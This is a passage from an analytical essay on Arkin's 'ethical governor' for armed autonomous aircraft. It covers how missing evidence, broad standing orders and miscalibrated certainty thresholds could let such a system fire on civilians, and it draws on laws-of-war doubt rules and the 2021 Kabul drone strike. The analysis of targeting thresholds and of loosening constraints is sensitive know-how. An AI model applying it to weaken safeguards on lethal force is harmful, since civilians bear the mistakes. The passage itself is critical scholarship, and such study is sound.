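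Not everyone in combat shoots too early. Arkin's article also cites interviews with 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, in which only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions at all during an engagement, although 80 per cent had had the opportunity. Historians dispute those figures. If they are even roughly right, many soldiers already hold their fire, though perhaps for reasons that have little to do with whether the target is lawful. A robot could have an advantage because designers can link its restraint to the quality of its evidence. Armies would also have to accept that restraint. An army that has paid millions for an aircraft may well write in an obligation to protect it, and the algorithm does not prevent that.

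### What happens when evidence is missing

The default may also protect people when the robot's information is incomplete, depending on how the program treats a fact that never reaches the evidence blackboard. The prototype's constraint interpreter was a logic program written in Lisp, and its designers do not state how it evaluates a term for which the blackboard holds no assertion. Many logic programs treat such a term as false, a convention known as the closed-world assumption. The analysis that follows applies that convention to the published rule. It is inferred from the form of the rule, and neither of the two published demonstrations tested it.

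When the perception system misses a fact, the error can prevent an attack or remove a reason to prevent it. For example, a convoy might stop beside a hospital when the robot's orders require it to attack convoys. If the system does not recognise the convoy, the obligation to attack evaluates to false and the robot does not fire. If it recognises the convoy but does not detect the hospital, the hospital prohibition evaluates to false, the obligation evaluates to true, and the attack proceeds to the last test.

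In any set of constraints without negations, deleting an assertion can make a true obligation or prohibition false, but it can never make a false one true. Firing requires a true obligation and no true prohibition, so missing evidence for an obligation can only make the robot more cautious, while missing evidence for a prohibition can only make it less cautious. The default of not firing therefore protects people when nobody has ordered the attack, but not when the robot has failed to detect a hazard.

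The proportionality test is a limited safeguard. It checks the prohibitions again for each position from which the aircraft might release a weapon, but it relies on the same evidence and cannot count patients in a building it has no record of. The design includes a feed from the Global Information Grid, a US military information network, which would help more because it could supply the locations of known hospitals even when smoke hides them from the camera. But if doctors set up a field hospital in a school that morning, it might not appear in the feed or on camera.

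Whether missing evidence blocks a shot depends on how the designer words each constraint. If the formula for the ban on attacks outside the mission boundaries is NOT TargetWithinKillZone, a missing position report makes the formula true and blocks the shot. The cultural-property formula needs an assertion that a landmark is nearby, so a missing report does not trigger the prohibition. A designer could make this formula equally cautious by requiring the evidence generator to post TargetClearOfLandmarks before the robot may fire.

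Another remedy is a three-valued logic, in which a statement can be true, false or unknown. The governor would then permit fire only if every prohibition evaluated to false. In the cultural-property formula, "true AND unknown" evaluates to unknown, so the robot would hold fire. Over a badly mapped city it might hold fire all day, and commanders would press for a looser standard. Someone would have to decide what evidence the program needs before it marks a hazard as false, perhaps a recent map and an unobstructed view of the area. Even then, this remedy, like the first, would handle missing evidence but not correct wrong evidence. If the camera had a clear view of the hospital but the software classified it as an office block, the program would mark the hazard as false rather than unknown.

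Repetition makes the problem worse. The governor recomputes the evidence for each proposal, so under the published rule an earlier refusal has no effect on later decisions. Suppose perception misses a hospital in 1 per cent of passes, and that the errors are independent. Over 100 passes, the chance that at least one proposal avoids the hospital prohibition is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. The real figure could be much lower, since errors tend to cluster and an aircraft that flies on after a refusal will not make 100 passes over one target. Still, a designer could easily remove much of the risk by keeping a hospital assertion on the blackboard for the rest of the mission once perception has posted it.

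### The objection to a filter after the controller

Musandu objects to the governor's position as well as its rules, because it constrains lethal actions that another component has already generated and does not generate lawful and effective ones itself. Arkin's group describes the governor as a deliberate bottleneck that forces a second opinion before the robot uses lethal force. Musandu replies that a bottleneck is the last thing an armed robot needs. He has in mind the OODA loop, a military model in which each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the side that completes the cycle faster gains the advantage.

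The delay is probably the smaller part of the problem. A computer can check a few dozen short logical formulas very quickly, although the search over weapons and release points could take longer. The designers require the governor to work in real time but publish no running times, so its speed is unknown.

Musandu's more serious charge is that the governor could become a "functionality choke". He argues that there are more situations in the world than programs to handle them, so the governor will probably have too few constraints and will block many legitimate attacks. Under the published rule, only a shortage of obligations has this effect, and it will make the robot useless to an army. A shortage of prohibitions will make the robot fire too readily. The first shortage could also make the second more dangerous, because an army frustrated by refusals could add an obligation as broad as "engage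 all enemy forces", leaving little besides the prohibitions and the proportionality test to restrain the robot.

The governor can request replanning, which is the designers' answer to the claim that a filter cannot propose anything better. It sends the planner the constraint that failed, and the planner can revise the tactics or the whole mission. If a target is too close to the edge of a kill zone, for example, the planner might have the aircraft follow it until the target moves further inside. In the 2016 account, the governor can also replace an unethical response with an acceptable alternative instead of the null response. The search for a less harmful weapon or release point already does something similar.

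These replies show that the architecture allows for better proposals, but the prototype offers little evidence that it can produce them. After the governor suppressed an attack, the simulated aircraft simply resumed its mission. A request for replanning is useful only if the planner can take the reason for the refusal into account. Otherwise, the controller may propose the same strike on the next pass.

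Musandu adds that the design seems to assume an indiscriminate weapon that only the governor holds back, which is hardly what one expects of an autonomous system. This fairly describes the demonstrations, where the controller proposed to attack every enemy target it identified. The designers chose this aggressive controller to test the governor, and they expect a deployed robot to have constraints inside the controller as well. Briggs sums up the idea with a steam engine analogy: "Don't shovel too much coal to begin with!" Formally, no behaviour should return an unethical lethal response to any stimulus.

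Arkin described his plans for such behaviours as initial thoughts that needed further research before general use. Even if those plans succeeded, a final check could still be justified, because the coordination function could combine individually lawful behaviours into an unlawful response. For instance, it could merge a lawful strike on a convoy with a turn to avoid an obstacle, so that the bomb lands on the houses beside the road. Only a component that examines the combined response could catch that error before the weapon leaves the aircraft.

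## Military necessity as a condition for firing

The governor's loop runs only while "military necessity exists". Arkin's group also based the obligations in the mission orders on military necessity, and used the term for a number from 1 to 5 that ranks a target's priority. These three uses serve different purposes, and none quite matches the term's legal meaning.

### A switch, an order and a number

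The loop condition is a single yes or no for the whole mission. The evidence generator posts assertions about the target and its surroundings, for example that the target is a muster (a gathering of soldiers) or is inside the kill zone. None of the assertions the designers describe concerns whether the attack is still militarily necessary, so a person presumably has to set the condition before take-off and withdraw it if circumstances change. In that case, a commander could respond to a ceasefire by withdrawing the condition, which would stop every attack without any change to the constraints, provided he can still communicate with the aircraft.

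An obligation applies to one kind of target. In the convoy simulation, the obligation is "Enemy convoys must be engaged". Unlike the loop condition, it can apply to a column of trucks but not to an anti-aircraft gun parked nearby. Commanders and their lawyers settle the wording before the mission.

The priority number sets how much civilian harm the program allows and helps determine which weapon it tries first. In both simulations the number was 2, because the planners knew of no high-priority targets in the area. It therefore reflected what people knew beforehand, and nothing the aircraft found could change it. The designers call this level "relatively low" when introducing the mission and "moderate" when describing the convoy, which suggests that they had not clearly defined the scale. They don't specify who would choose the number in a real operation, though the staff who already rank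 targets would be the most natural choice.

In legal terms, the priority number resembles the "anticipated military advantage" that lawyers weigh against civilian harm when they judge proportionality. A high number does not make a target eligible for attack. If intelligence officers rank an enemy command vehicle at 5 but the orders mention only tanks and convoys, the governor will block the shot because no obligation covers that vehicle. However, an obligation might lapse if the priority is too low. The designers remark that the convoy obligation holds "at this level of military necessity", so its formula may include a minimum priority, but they did not publish the formula.

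### Why the absence of a prohibition is not enough

The designers let only nonlethal action and "obligated ethical lethal force" through the governor, so it blocks lethal action that is neither forbidden nor obligatory.

The argument for requiring an obligation before the robot may fire starts from a presumption against killing. When a rifleman shoots an enemy, his army has given him a general reason by sending him to fight, and he adds his own judgment that this shot will serve the mission. The robot cannot make that judgment. If it fired whenever no prohibition applied, the only reason for the killing would be that nobody had forbidden it, and any list of prohibitions is likely to have gaps. Requiring an obligation means that a person must decide beforehand that attacks on this kind of target are worth making.

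"Obligation" is a slightly odd name, because within the governor an obligation works as permission to take a shot that the program would otherwise block. A pilot who has orders to destroy a convoy and lets it pass has disobeyed. The governor doesn't enforce that kind of duty, because it acts only when the controller proposes to fire. If the controller flies past the convoy without proposing to fire, the governor does nothing and the obligation remains unfulfilled.

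When an aggressive controller is attached, a licence to fire has much the same effect as a command. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, wrote of an enemy soldier who ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of that detail. Michael Walzer retells the story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, the book from which Arkin took the principle of double intention. The law allowed Orwell either to shoot or to refrain. The simulated aircraft's controller proposed to attack every enemy target it identified, so under an order to engage enemy soldiers it would have fired at the man Orwell spared. By leaving out permissions, Arkin removed the robot's freedom to attack lawful targets that its orders omit, but also gave it no way to choose to spare those they include.

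### What lawyers mean by necessity

The classic definition of military necessity comes from the Lieber Code, instructions that the jurist Francis Lieber drafted for the Union Army in 1863. It covers measures that are indispensable for securing the ends of the war and are also lawful under the laws and usages of war. Because the measures must be lawful, an army may not use necessity as an excuse to break the rules, for example by shooting prisoners who slow its advance. Some German writers before the First World War held that necessity could override the rules, a doctrine known as *Kriegsraison*, but the war crimes tribunals after 1945 rejected it.

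Schmitt, a retired US Air Force lawyer who co-wrote *Out of the loop*, thinks no principle is more central to the laws of war, or more misunderstood, than military necessity. He complains that people have invoked it both to justify horrendous abuses and to impose impractical restrictions.

Military necessity gives an army wide freedom to use force within the other laws of war. On the usual reading, an enemy soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, even when he is asleep or cooking dinner, and the attacker need not show that killing him will help win the war. The test for objects is stricter. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

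The laws of war do not require a soldier to attack every lawful target; any such duty comes from his orders. The governor is therefore stricter than those laws when it blocks a shot at a lawful target, such as a lone enemy truck, only because the orders do not include that target.

### How an order passes the test

The extra strictness depends on how people write the obligations. American rules of engagement often state what forces *may* do, but the type field in a constraint has no value for "may". Suppose a staff officer must load the rule "Aircraft may attack enemy convoys in the kill zone". If she leaves it out, the robot cannot attack convoys at all, but entering it as an obligation turns a permission into a duty. The program cannot detect this change, because the record holds the text of the order but has no field for the reason the attack is needed.

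An order to engage all enemy forces would remove the requirement almost entirely. Call this obligation O*. One true obligation is enough, so O₁ OR O₂ OR … OR O* is true whenever the robot has identified an enemy. For enemy targets, the obligation term then drops out of the formula for firing:

Fire = A AND D AND NOT (F₁ OR F₂ OR …) AND H

This is the permissive rule that Arkin set out to avoid. An officer cannot correct it by adding narrower obligations, because another obligation can only widen the range of permitted shots. She would have to delete the obligation O*, switch off its active flag or add prohibitions.

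The relabelled order does leave a record. If the robot destroys a convoy for no good reason, investigators can see which rule permitted the attack and find out who approved it. That may make officers more careful, but it doesn't require them to have a good reason when they load the order.

### Whether necessity also protects enemy soldiers

Lawyers disagree about whether an army may kill an enemy fighter whom it could easily capture. Reeves and Thurnher (2013) report that most legal scholars see no duty to consider capture before attacking an enemy in an armed conflict, although a "vocal and determined" group disagrees. On the majority view, an enemy fighter remains a target until he surrenders or is too badly wounded or sick to fight, and if he wants to surrender, he must make that clear.

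The best-known challenge came in May 2009, when the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published its Interpretive Guidance on civilians who take a direct part in fighting. Most of the document deals with when such people lose and regain protection from attack. For example, a fighter who leaves an armed group becomes protected again, though a state may still prosecute him for what he did earlier.

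Section IX of the Guidance goes further by limiting force against lawful targets to what is actually necessary to achieve a legitimate military purpose in the prevailing circumstances. Its example is an unarmed civilian sitting in a restaurant and passing targeting information to an air force by phone. If the restaurant is in an area that the opposing army firmly controls, its soldiers may be able to arrest him without additional risk to themselves or bystanders. The Guidance accepts that this limit will rarely matter in large battles, and it does not require troops to take extra risks to capture an armed enemy alive.

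W. Hays Parks, a longtime US Defense Department lawyer who had taken part in the expert meetings behind the Guidance, attacked the section in a 2010 article subtitled "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". He argued that the experts had met to decide when civilians take part in hostilities, and that the ICRC had no mandate to add a rule about how soldiers may fight lawful targets. He also thought the section applied standards from policing, where officers use lethal force only as a last resort.

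The complaint about the mandate has some force, but the subject was on the experts' agenda more than a year before the Guidance was published. *Summary Report* (Melzer, 2008) lists restraints on the use of force in direct attack as the first topic after the opening session of an expert meeting in Geneva on 5 and 6 February 2008. Nils Melzer, an ICRC legal adviser, wrote both the report and the Guidance. The agenda shows only that the experts had a chance to discuss the subject. Parks's objection that the rule is wrong in law must be judged by the treaties and state practice.

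Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, took up that question in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013). He concluded from the drafting history of Additional Protocol I, including its protection of people who are *hors de combat* and its ban on superfluous injury, that in narrow circumstances an army must capture an enemy if killing him is plainly unnecessary. He stressed that the duty would seldom arise in ordinary combat. Jens David Ohlin, then a law professor at Cornell, disagreed in *The Duty to Capture* (2013), arguing that "necessity" means different things in different bodies of law. In human rights law, which governs policing, it means using the least harmful method that will work. In the laws of war it keeps Lieber's broader sense, so the word alone cannot establish a duty to capture.

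Another argument derives the limit from the principle of necessity. If necessity permits killing only for military advantage, an army may not choose killing over capture out of revenge or to avoid the trouble of a trial. This restricts an army's reasons as well as its methods. The argument is harder for the majority to dismiss because it does not borrow a standard from policing, but the restriction is also much harder to enforce because an army can nearly always name some military advantage.

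The disagreement persists partly because the two camps start from different premises. Military lawyers tend to take war as given and treat legal limits as marginal adjustments, while humanitarian lawyers start from human dignity and expect war to be justified. Arkin's design draws on both views. The robot starts with no authority to kill, as a humanitarian lawyer might wish, but a commander's order is enough to grant it.

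### What each view would add to the constraints

The majority view would require the least programming. The robot would need a prohibition that protects people who have surrendered or are incapacitated, which none of the published constraints provides:

TargetIsPerson AND (TargetSurrendered OR TargetIncapacitated)

Detecting surrender from the air is difficult but sometimes possible. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island signalled their surrender to an unarmed drone from the battleship USS Wisconsin, whose crew were watching through the drone's camera. A governor would need perception software that could recognise such a signal without human help.

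Section IX would require a further prohibition that is true whenever lethal force is manifestly unnecessary. To evaluate it, the evidence generator would need data on whether friendly troops are close by, how long they would take to arrive, whether the target is armed and what could go wrong during an arrest. An aircraft cannot take prisoners, so it would also have to keep the target in view and signal troops on the ground to capture him. The design already includes a message to friendly forces, but only for an enemy who has surrendered or been wounded.

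If section IX is right, robots might also face a stricter duty than soldiers. The Guidance does not require troops to endanger themselves to capture an armed man. If an army can sacrifice a robot without reservation, as Arkin argues, danger to the robot does little to justify killing. A ground robot that could block a doorway and wait might have to do so where a soldier could lawfully shoot. Danger to bystanders, or to the troops who come to make the arrest, would still count as a reason to fire.

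Goodman's position would need a similar prohibition with a narrower condition, perhaps TargetDefenceless AND CaptureFeasible AND NoAddedRisk. The condition would be true only in clear cases, so a robot that lacked evidence for any of the three could still fire. The active flag could encode Ohlin's distinction. Before each mission, lawyers would decide which body of law applied, and staff would activate a capture-first constraint for a policing operation and leave it inactive for a battle. People would then have more time to decide a disputed legal question, but the mission could change from one kind of operation to the other without the flag being updated.

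No formula about the target could enforce the limit on reasons for firing, because those reasons belong to whoever wrote the order. The designers could add a purpose field to each obligation and have a lawyer reject any entry that does not state a military aim, but the program could not tell whether the stated aim was the real one.

### A convoy that no longer matters

A change in circumstances during a mission shows the difference between a standing order and a reason. Suppose that at 6 a.m. the staff load "Enemy convoys must be engaged" with a priority of 2. Intelligence officers expect six trucks to carry shells to an enemy garrison, which friendly troops plan to assault at noon. The aircraft does not find the trucks until 3 p.m., on an open road inside the kill zone with no civilians nearby. The table gives three versions of what the aircraft finds.

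| State of the convoy | Prototype | Majority view of the law | Section IX view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreating, with the garrison's soldiers aboard | Fire | Lawful | Probably lawful, since nobody could stop the trucks without a fight |
| Cut off and out of fuel, with soldiers who have not surrendered | Fire | Lawful until they surrender | Doubtful if nearby infantry can capture them safely |
| Empty and abandoned, an hour before a ceasefire | Fire | Doubtful, because destroying the trucks may offer no definite advantage | The same doubt, since section IX concerns force against people |

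The prototype's output stays the same in every case because the published constraints contain no term for the convoy's direction, its cargo or the purpose of the attack. The vehicles are still an enemy convoy, so the obligation evaluates to true. A commander could turn off the loop condition or deactivate the obligation, but only if he learned what had happened and had a working link to the aircraft.

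Retreat alone does not protect soldiers from lawful attack. In February 1991, coalition aircraft bombed Iraqi columns leaving Kuwait on the road to Basra, which journalists named the Highway of Death. The US Defense Department told Congress the following year that the law permits attacks on enemy forces whether advancing, retreating or standing still, since a retreating army can regroup. Most military lawyers accept this, though the pictures of the burnt-out vehicles appalled many people.

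Arkin and colleagues now think a test programme should take that kind of reaction into account. They add other concerns to the legal minimum, including honour, which may lead a commander to abandon a lawful attack, and the risk that lawful killing today will create a new generation of enemies. The 2009 obligation depends only on whether the target is a convoy, but a robot that applied Arkin and colleagues' definition of military necessity at the moment of firing would have to spare the empty trucks if destroying them brought no military advantage.

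The staff could have avoided most of the trouble by writing the reason for the attack into the obligation:

TargetIsEnemyConvoy AND TargetMovingTowardGarrison AND GarrisonHeldByEnemy AND TimeBeforeNoon

By three o'clock this formula is false in all three cases, so the governor withholds fire. If missing assertions count as false, the formula also works better when the radio link is lost, because a robot that receives no information about the garrison will hold its fire. A prohibition such as TargetNoLongerUseful would not block a shot until someone told the robot that the target had lost its value.

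The drawback of the longer formula is that the garrison's soldiers would escape in the first case and might be defending the next town within a week. To prevent that, the commander can write a second obligation to attack retreating troops before they reach the town. That order is lawful on the majority view, and it would require him to decide before the aircraft takes off that retreating soldiers are worth killing.

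## How certain the robot must be of its target

An order such as TargetIsEnemyConvoy AND TimeBeforeNoon combines the time, which the robot can measure exactly, with the target's identity, which it can only estimate. From the air, trucks carrying shells may look much like trucks carrying flour. Arkin's group therefore had the perception software attach a confidence score to each identification, and the robot does not fire when that score is too low.

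### The certainty value and the threshold

For each object or person it detects, the software reports a pair (p, λ), where p is a class and λ is a certainty value. The designers give no scale for λ, but it is most naturally read as a probability between 0 and 1. The software might report a man walking along a ditch with a long object on his shoulder as (combatant, 0.7).

Before the mission, staff set an evidential threshold, τ, for each relevant class. If τ for combatants is 0.95, the robot's certainty that the man by the ditch is a combatant is too low. Under the rule Briggs sets out, the response to him is null, so the controller proposes no shot.

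Separate thresholds are useful because some mistakes have worse consequences than others. The army loses a chance to fire if the software mistakes a soldier for a farmer, but a farmer mistaken for a soldier may die. Staff could reasonably require much stronger evidence for "combatant" than for "noncombatant". They might also set a higher threshold for people on foot than for tanks, which few civilians drive.

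The robot may not attack a target below the threshold, but the designers suggest that it could use specific tactics to become more certain. An aircraft could circle to see the man from the other side, or wait until he lowers the object and starts digging with it. It could also check the Global Information Grid for reports about the area. None of these tactics involves lethal force, so there is no reason for the governor to block them.

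The 2009 design does not specify the methods for combining evidence, which its designers had yet to determine but thought would likely be probabilistic. They also published no value for τ. They assumed that target discrimination, including its measures of uncertainty, would be accurate. The published demonstrations do not test this assumption because they contain no sensor noise.

### What a threshold of 0.95 allows

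A threshold has a definite meaning only if the certainty values are calibrated, meaning they match how often the software is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Likewise, when calibrated perception software assigns a λ of 0.95, it names the target's class correctly 95 per cent of the time.

If the software is calibrated and τ is 0.95, every target the robot attacks has a λ of at least 0.95, so on average up to 5 of every 100 attacks will be against something it has misidentified. The average is 5 if every target only just reaches the threshold, and 1 if the mean λ is 0.99. If all 100 targets have a λ of exactly 0.95 and the errors are independent, there is about a 38 per cent chance of more than five errors.

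One mistaken engagement can kill many civilians. If the software classifies a vehicle with 20 people aboard as a troop carrier with a λ of 0.95, there is a 5 per cent chance that it is a bus, so the expected number of civilian deaths from destroying it is 20 × 0.05, or one. The published algorithm does not use this uncertainty in any later step, so its estimate of civilian harm leaves out the possibility that the passengers are civilians.

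Someone choosing τ could start from the costs of each kind of mistake. Let B be the value of killing a real combatant and C the harm of killing a civilian by mistake, both compared with not firing. The expected value of firing is λB − (1 − λ)C. This is zero when λ equals C/(B + C), so a planner who wanted to balance the two would set τ at that point. The same equation gives the judgment behind any threshold:

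C/B = τ/(1 − τ)

For τ = 0.95, the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. Someone who chooses 0.95 on these grounds treats a wrongful killing as 19 times as bad as a correct killing is good.

| τ | Most wrong identifications per 100 engagements, on average | Badness of a wrongful killing relative to the good of a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 99 |

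The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91. A robot might need only slightly more certainty than that to kill someone, even though a court can release a prisoner when new evidence turns up. The threshold also depends on B, the benefit of acting, which differs between the two cases and from one target to another. A gunner about to fire on a crowded bridge may kill dozens of people if the robot waits, so B is large and the threshold is lower. For a rifleman asleep in a barn, B is much smaller and the threshold is higher.

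If the gunner and the sleeping man are both classed as "combatants", a single threshold for each class treats them the same. Staff would need narrower classes, or a τ that varies with the threat. The formula also assumes that a robot that holds its fire has no later chance to shoot. If the robot can keep watching and fire a minute later, waiting has added value, and the threshold should be higher.

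### Why an accurate sensor can be wrong half the time

A sensor that is "95 per cent accurate" does not necessarily meet a threshold of 0.95, because the certainty of an identification also depends on what share of the people it observes are legitimate targets.

A sensor's sensitivity is the share of combatants it flags as combatants, and its specificity is the share of civilians it does not flag. Suppose both are 95 per cent, and the robot flies over a town where 1 person in 20 is a combatant. Of every 2,000 people, 100 are combatants and 1,900 are civilians. The sensor flags 95 of the combatants and 95 of the civilians (5 per cent), so only half of the people it flags are combatants.

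The sensor is unlikely to misidentify any one civilian, but there are so many civilians that the mistakes add up. On a battlefield where half the people are combatants, 95 per cent of those flagged by the same sensor would be combatants. In a city where 1 person in 100 is a combatant, about 16 per cent would be. For 95 per cent of the people flagged in the town to be combatants, a sensor with the same sensitivity could misidentify no more than 1 civilian in 380.

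The effect of further evidence is easier to see with odds. In the town, the odds that a random person is a combatant are 1 to 19. The sensor flags a combatant 95 per cent of the time and a civilian 5 per cent of the time, so a flag is 19 times as likely for a combatant as for a civilian. Multiplying the original odds by this figure, called the likelihood ratio, gives 19 to 19, or even odds. If the sensor flags the person again on a second look, and the errors of the two looks are independent, the odds become 19 to 1 and the probability rises to 95 per cent, which would just meet a τ of 0.95.

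Manoeuvring for a better view can therefore help a great deal, provided that the second look is independent of the first. If a shovel resembles a rifle in the first camera image, it will probably resemble one in another image from the same angle. A program that multiplied the odds by 19 each time would report 95 per cent certainty after two images and over 99 per cent after three, although the images after the first added almost no information. An image from the other side, or a report from someone on the ground, would provide more evidence than a hundred more images from the same angle.

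Repeated checks create a related risk if the perception software computes λ from the latest image alone. For a civilian, λ might stay around 0.8 and then jump to 0.96 when he turns towards the sun. The robot would fire because of that one image and ignore all the others. Even if the software is calibrated across randomly selected images, it may be wrong far more often about targets selected because λ happened to peak. Computing λ from all the images of a person, and allowing for how much they overlap, avoids the problem.

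### Whether certainty values hold up in the field

A change in the base rate can also ruin calibration. Suppose engineers test a classifier on a set of images in which half the people are combatants. A flag in that set means a 95 per cent chance of a combatant, so they have the software report λ = 0.95. They then send the robot to the town, where the camera works as well as it did in the test but combatants are rarer, so the same flag means only a 50 per cent chance. The software still reports 0.95 and the target still passes the threshold, but about 50 of every 100 engagements are now mistakes instead of 5.

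An engineer who knew the new base rate could correct λ with simple arithmetic. But nobody counts the combatants on a particular street, and their proportion can change within an hour as families flee or a platoon moves in.

The classifier itself may also get worse when smoke, camouflage or unfamiliar vehicles make its images differ from its training data. Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the image classifiers of the time tended to be overconfident, and that a simple adjustment could largely correct this on images like those it was tuned on. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods on data increasingly unlike the training data, including blurred and noisy images. They found that calibration deteriorated as the difference grew, and that an adjustment tuned on ordinary images gave much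 less protection on altered ones.

The US Air Force had a similar experience with an experimental program that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. The program had learned to recognise a missile from an oblique angle but then had to find several missiles from almost directly above. According to Defense One, a news site that covers the US military, the program calculated its success rate as 90 per cent, but Simpson estimated it at about 25 per cent. A robot using that program with a τ of 0.9 could have fired at the wrong target about three times in four.

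Low accuracy is less dangerous when the software also reports low certainty. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyse images. In snow, Maven's figure could fall below 30 per cent. If its certainty values fell by as much, a robot that relied on it would hold its fire on snowy days. The reported figures cover only accuracy, so they don't show whether Maven's certainty also falls in snow.

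The information made public in 2025 and 2026 is more about how armies use such software than about its calibration. No army appears to have published how often the software correctly identified targets that it scored at 0.95 in combat. Such a figure would be hard to produce because investigators may find only wreckage after a strike, and they seldom look into the people the robot assessed but did not attack. Enemies who learn which features the classifier uses will also change their appearance, so last month's figures may not apply to this month's targets.

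To show with 95 per cent confidence that a classifier is wrong no more than 5 per cent of the time, testers need at least 59 independent cases without an error. To show that it is wrong no more than 1 per cent of the time, they need 299. The cases would have to resemble those the robot will meet, and testers might need a new set for each kind of terrain and target.

### What the law requires in cases of doubt

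Additional Protocol I, which most states have ratified but the United States has not, contains two rules on doubt. Under Article 50, if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as a civilian. Article 52 covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt about whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

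The rules can differ for a vehicle and its driver. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, explain in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the presumption in Article 52 does not extend to means of transport, because armies and civilians both use them. It therefore does not cover a truck that may be carrying either shells or flour. Article 50 does cover the driver if his status is in doubt, so a robot that considered only the truck would apply too weak a rule.

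Neither article states how much doubt is enough. If the slightest doubt counted, τ would have to be 1, and a robot that reasons with probabilities would never fire at anyone. But Britain applies the rules only to "substantial doubt", and Norway's military manual, as Nasu and Watts describe it, weighs the degree of doubt against the importance of the attack and the consequences of not carrying it out. Norway's approach is close to the cost formula above, but the manual gives no value for C/B.

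The drafters of Article 50 did not have a formula in mind. They replaced "presumed" with "considered" to avoid confusion with the separate presumption that captured fighters have prisoner-of-war status until a tribunal decides. Several delegations also wanted wording that a soldier could easily understand. Nasu and Watts conclude that the article requires only that soldiers treat a person as a civilian when they have real doubt about him.

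The United States long rejected even this as a legal duty. The 2015 edition of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It objected that such a presumption would demand "a degree of certainty that would not account for the realities of war", and warned that an enemy would exploit it by mixing his fighters with civilians. The manual did forbid attacks based on merely hypothetical or speculative ideas about a target.

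On 31 July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed its position. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The department also announced a new section on the duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets, but affirmed that commanders may still act at "the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

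The new text does not give a number either. "Indicates" could mean that a target is more likely than not to be military, or that the evidence is much stronger. According to a footnote, readers should not treat the presumption as a complex rule of evidence like those in legal proceedings. The effect of the change depends on how commanders may overcome the presumption, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. For a programmer, asking how commanders may do this amounts to asking for τ.

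It is also unclear how much American practice changed. Michael Meier, an Army lawyer, maintained that the presumption reflected existing US practice. *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a later Articles of War article in the same series as Nasu and Watts's, disputes this. The joint targeting publication Meier relied on calls for precautions, but a search of it for "presume" and "presumption" returned no results.

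The new presumption is closer to the governor's default than Additional Protocol I is. Article 50's presumption applies only when there is doubt, whereas under the manual a commander starts by presuming protection and needs information to depart from that presumption. Nasu and Watts criticise the manual for going further than the treaty, and ask whether soldiers may still aim a weapon or measure the range to a target before they have overcome the presumption. The question is easy to answer for the governor, which restricts only lethal responses and lets the aircraft aim its camera anywhere.

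The strongest practical objection to presuming that a doubtful building is immune from attack is weaker for a robot, which has no life to risk. During the negotiations on Article 52, the American delegation argued that a soldier risking his life could not be expected to make that presumption in the heat of the moment. If no friendly troops are in danger, an army would find it hard to justify letting a robot attack with as little certainty as it allows an infantryman under fire.

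Article 50 should affect the estimate of civilian harm as well as the choice of target. If the robot attacks a tank and an unidentified man is standing beside it, he counts as a civilian when the attacker assesses whether the expected harm is excessive. Holding fire below τ protects him only from being the target. To comply fully, the program would also have to count every unidentified person as a noncombatant when it estimates the harm from attacking another target. The designers do not explain how the prototype counts such people.

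A legal adviser must therefore choose τ without a figure from the treaty or the manual. A value of 0.55 for people in a crowded town would be very hard to defend, since it would allow almost as many wrong attacks as right ones. The rules do not settle whether 0.9 or 0.99 is enough.

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and commanders expected another attack. Analysts had followed the car for about eight hours and believed its driver was preparing a bombing for the Islamic State. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he and his colleagues had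 loaded into the car apparently held water.

The military said it had acted with "reasonable certainty", a common American standard for identifying a target that has no agreed numerical value. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the case and found no violation of the law. He blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and recommended measures to counter the bias. He reported that the video showed a child near the scene about two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss.

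The analysts' mistake resembles a program's error of counting overlapping images as independent evidence. A bomber might load heavy containers into his car, but so might a man fetching water for his family. If both are equally likely to do it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation should not change the odds that the driver is a bomber. Someone who already believed he was a bomber could see each stop and each container as further confirmation. White Corollas are also so common in Kabul that a match with the suspected model was weak evidence.

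A governor would have needed the same information and could have reached the same result. If its perception software had learned to associate such behaviour with car bombs, λ might have risen with every stop. The error shows that people can watch a target for hours, feel sure of it and be wrong. It does not show that the standard was too low, because any threshold below 1 permits some mistakes, and one strike is not enough to estimate how often they occur.

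Old information can be just as misleading. In the first hours of the 2026 war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed almost 170 people, most of them children, according to RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*. Iran's military had once occupied the building. The US government had intelligence that it had become a school, but defence officials said this never reached the planners. The old record might have justified a high λ when it was new. A building's certainty value should fall as the record ages, but the 2009 design has no rule for this.

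### Lavender and the choice of a threshold

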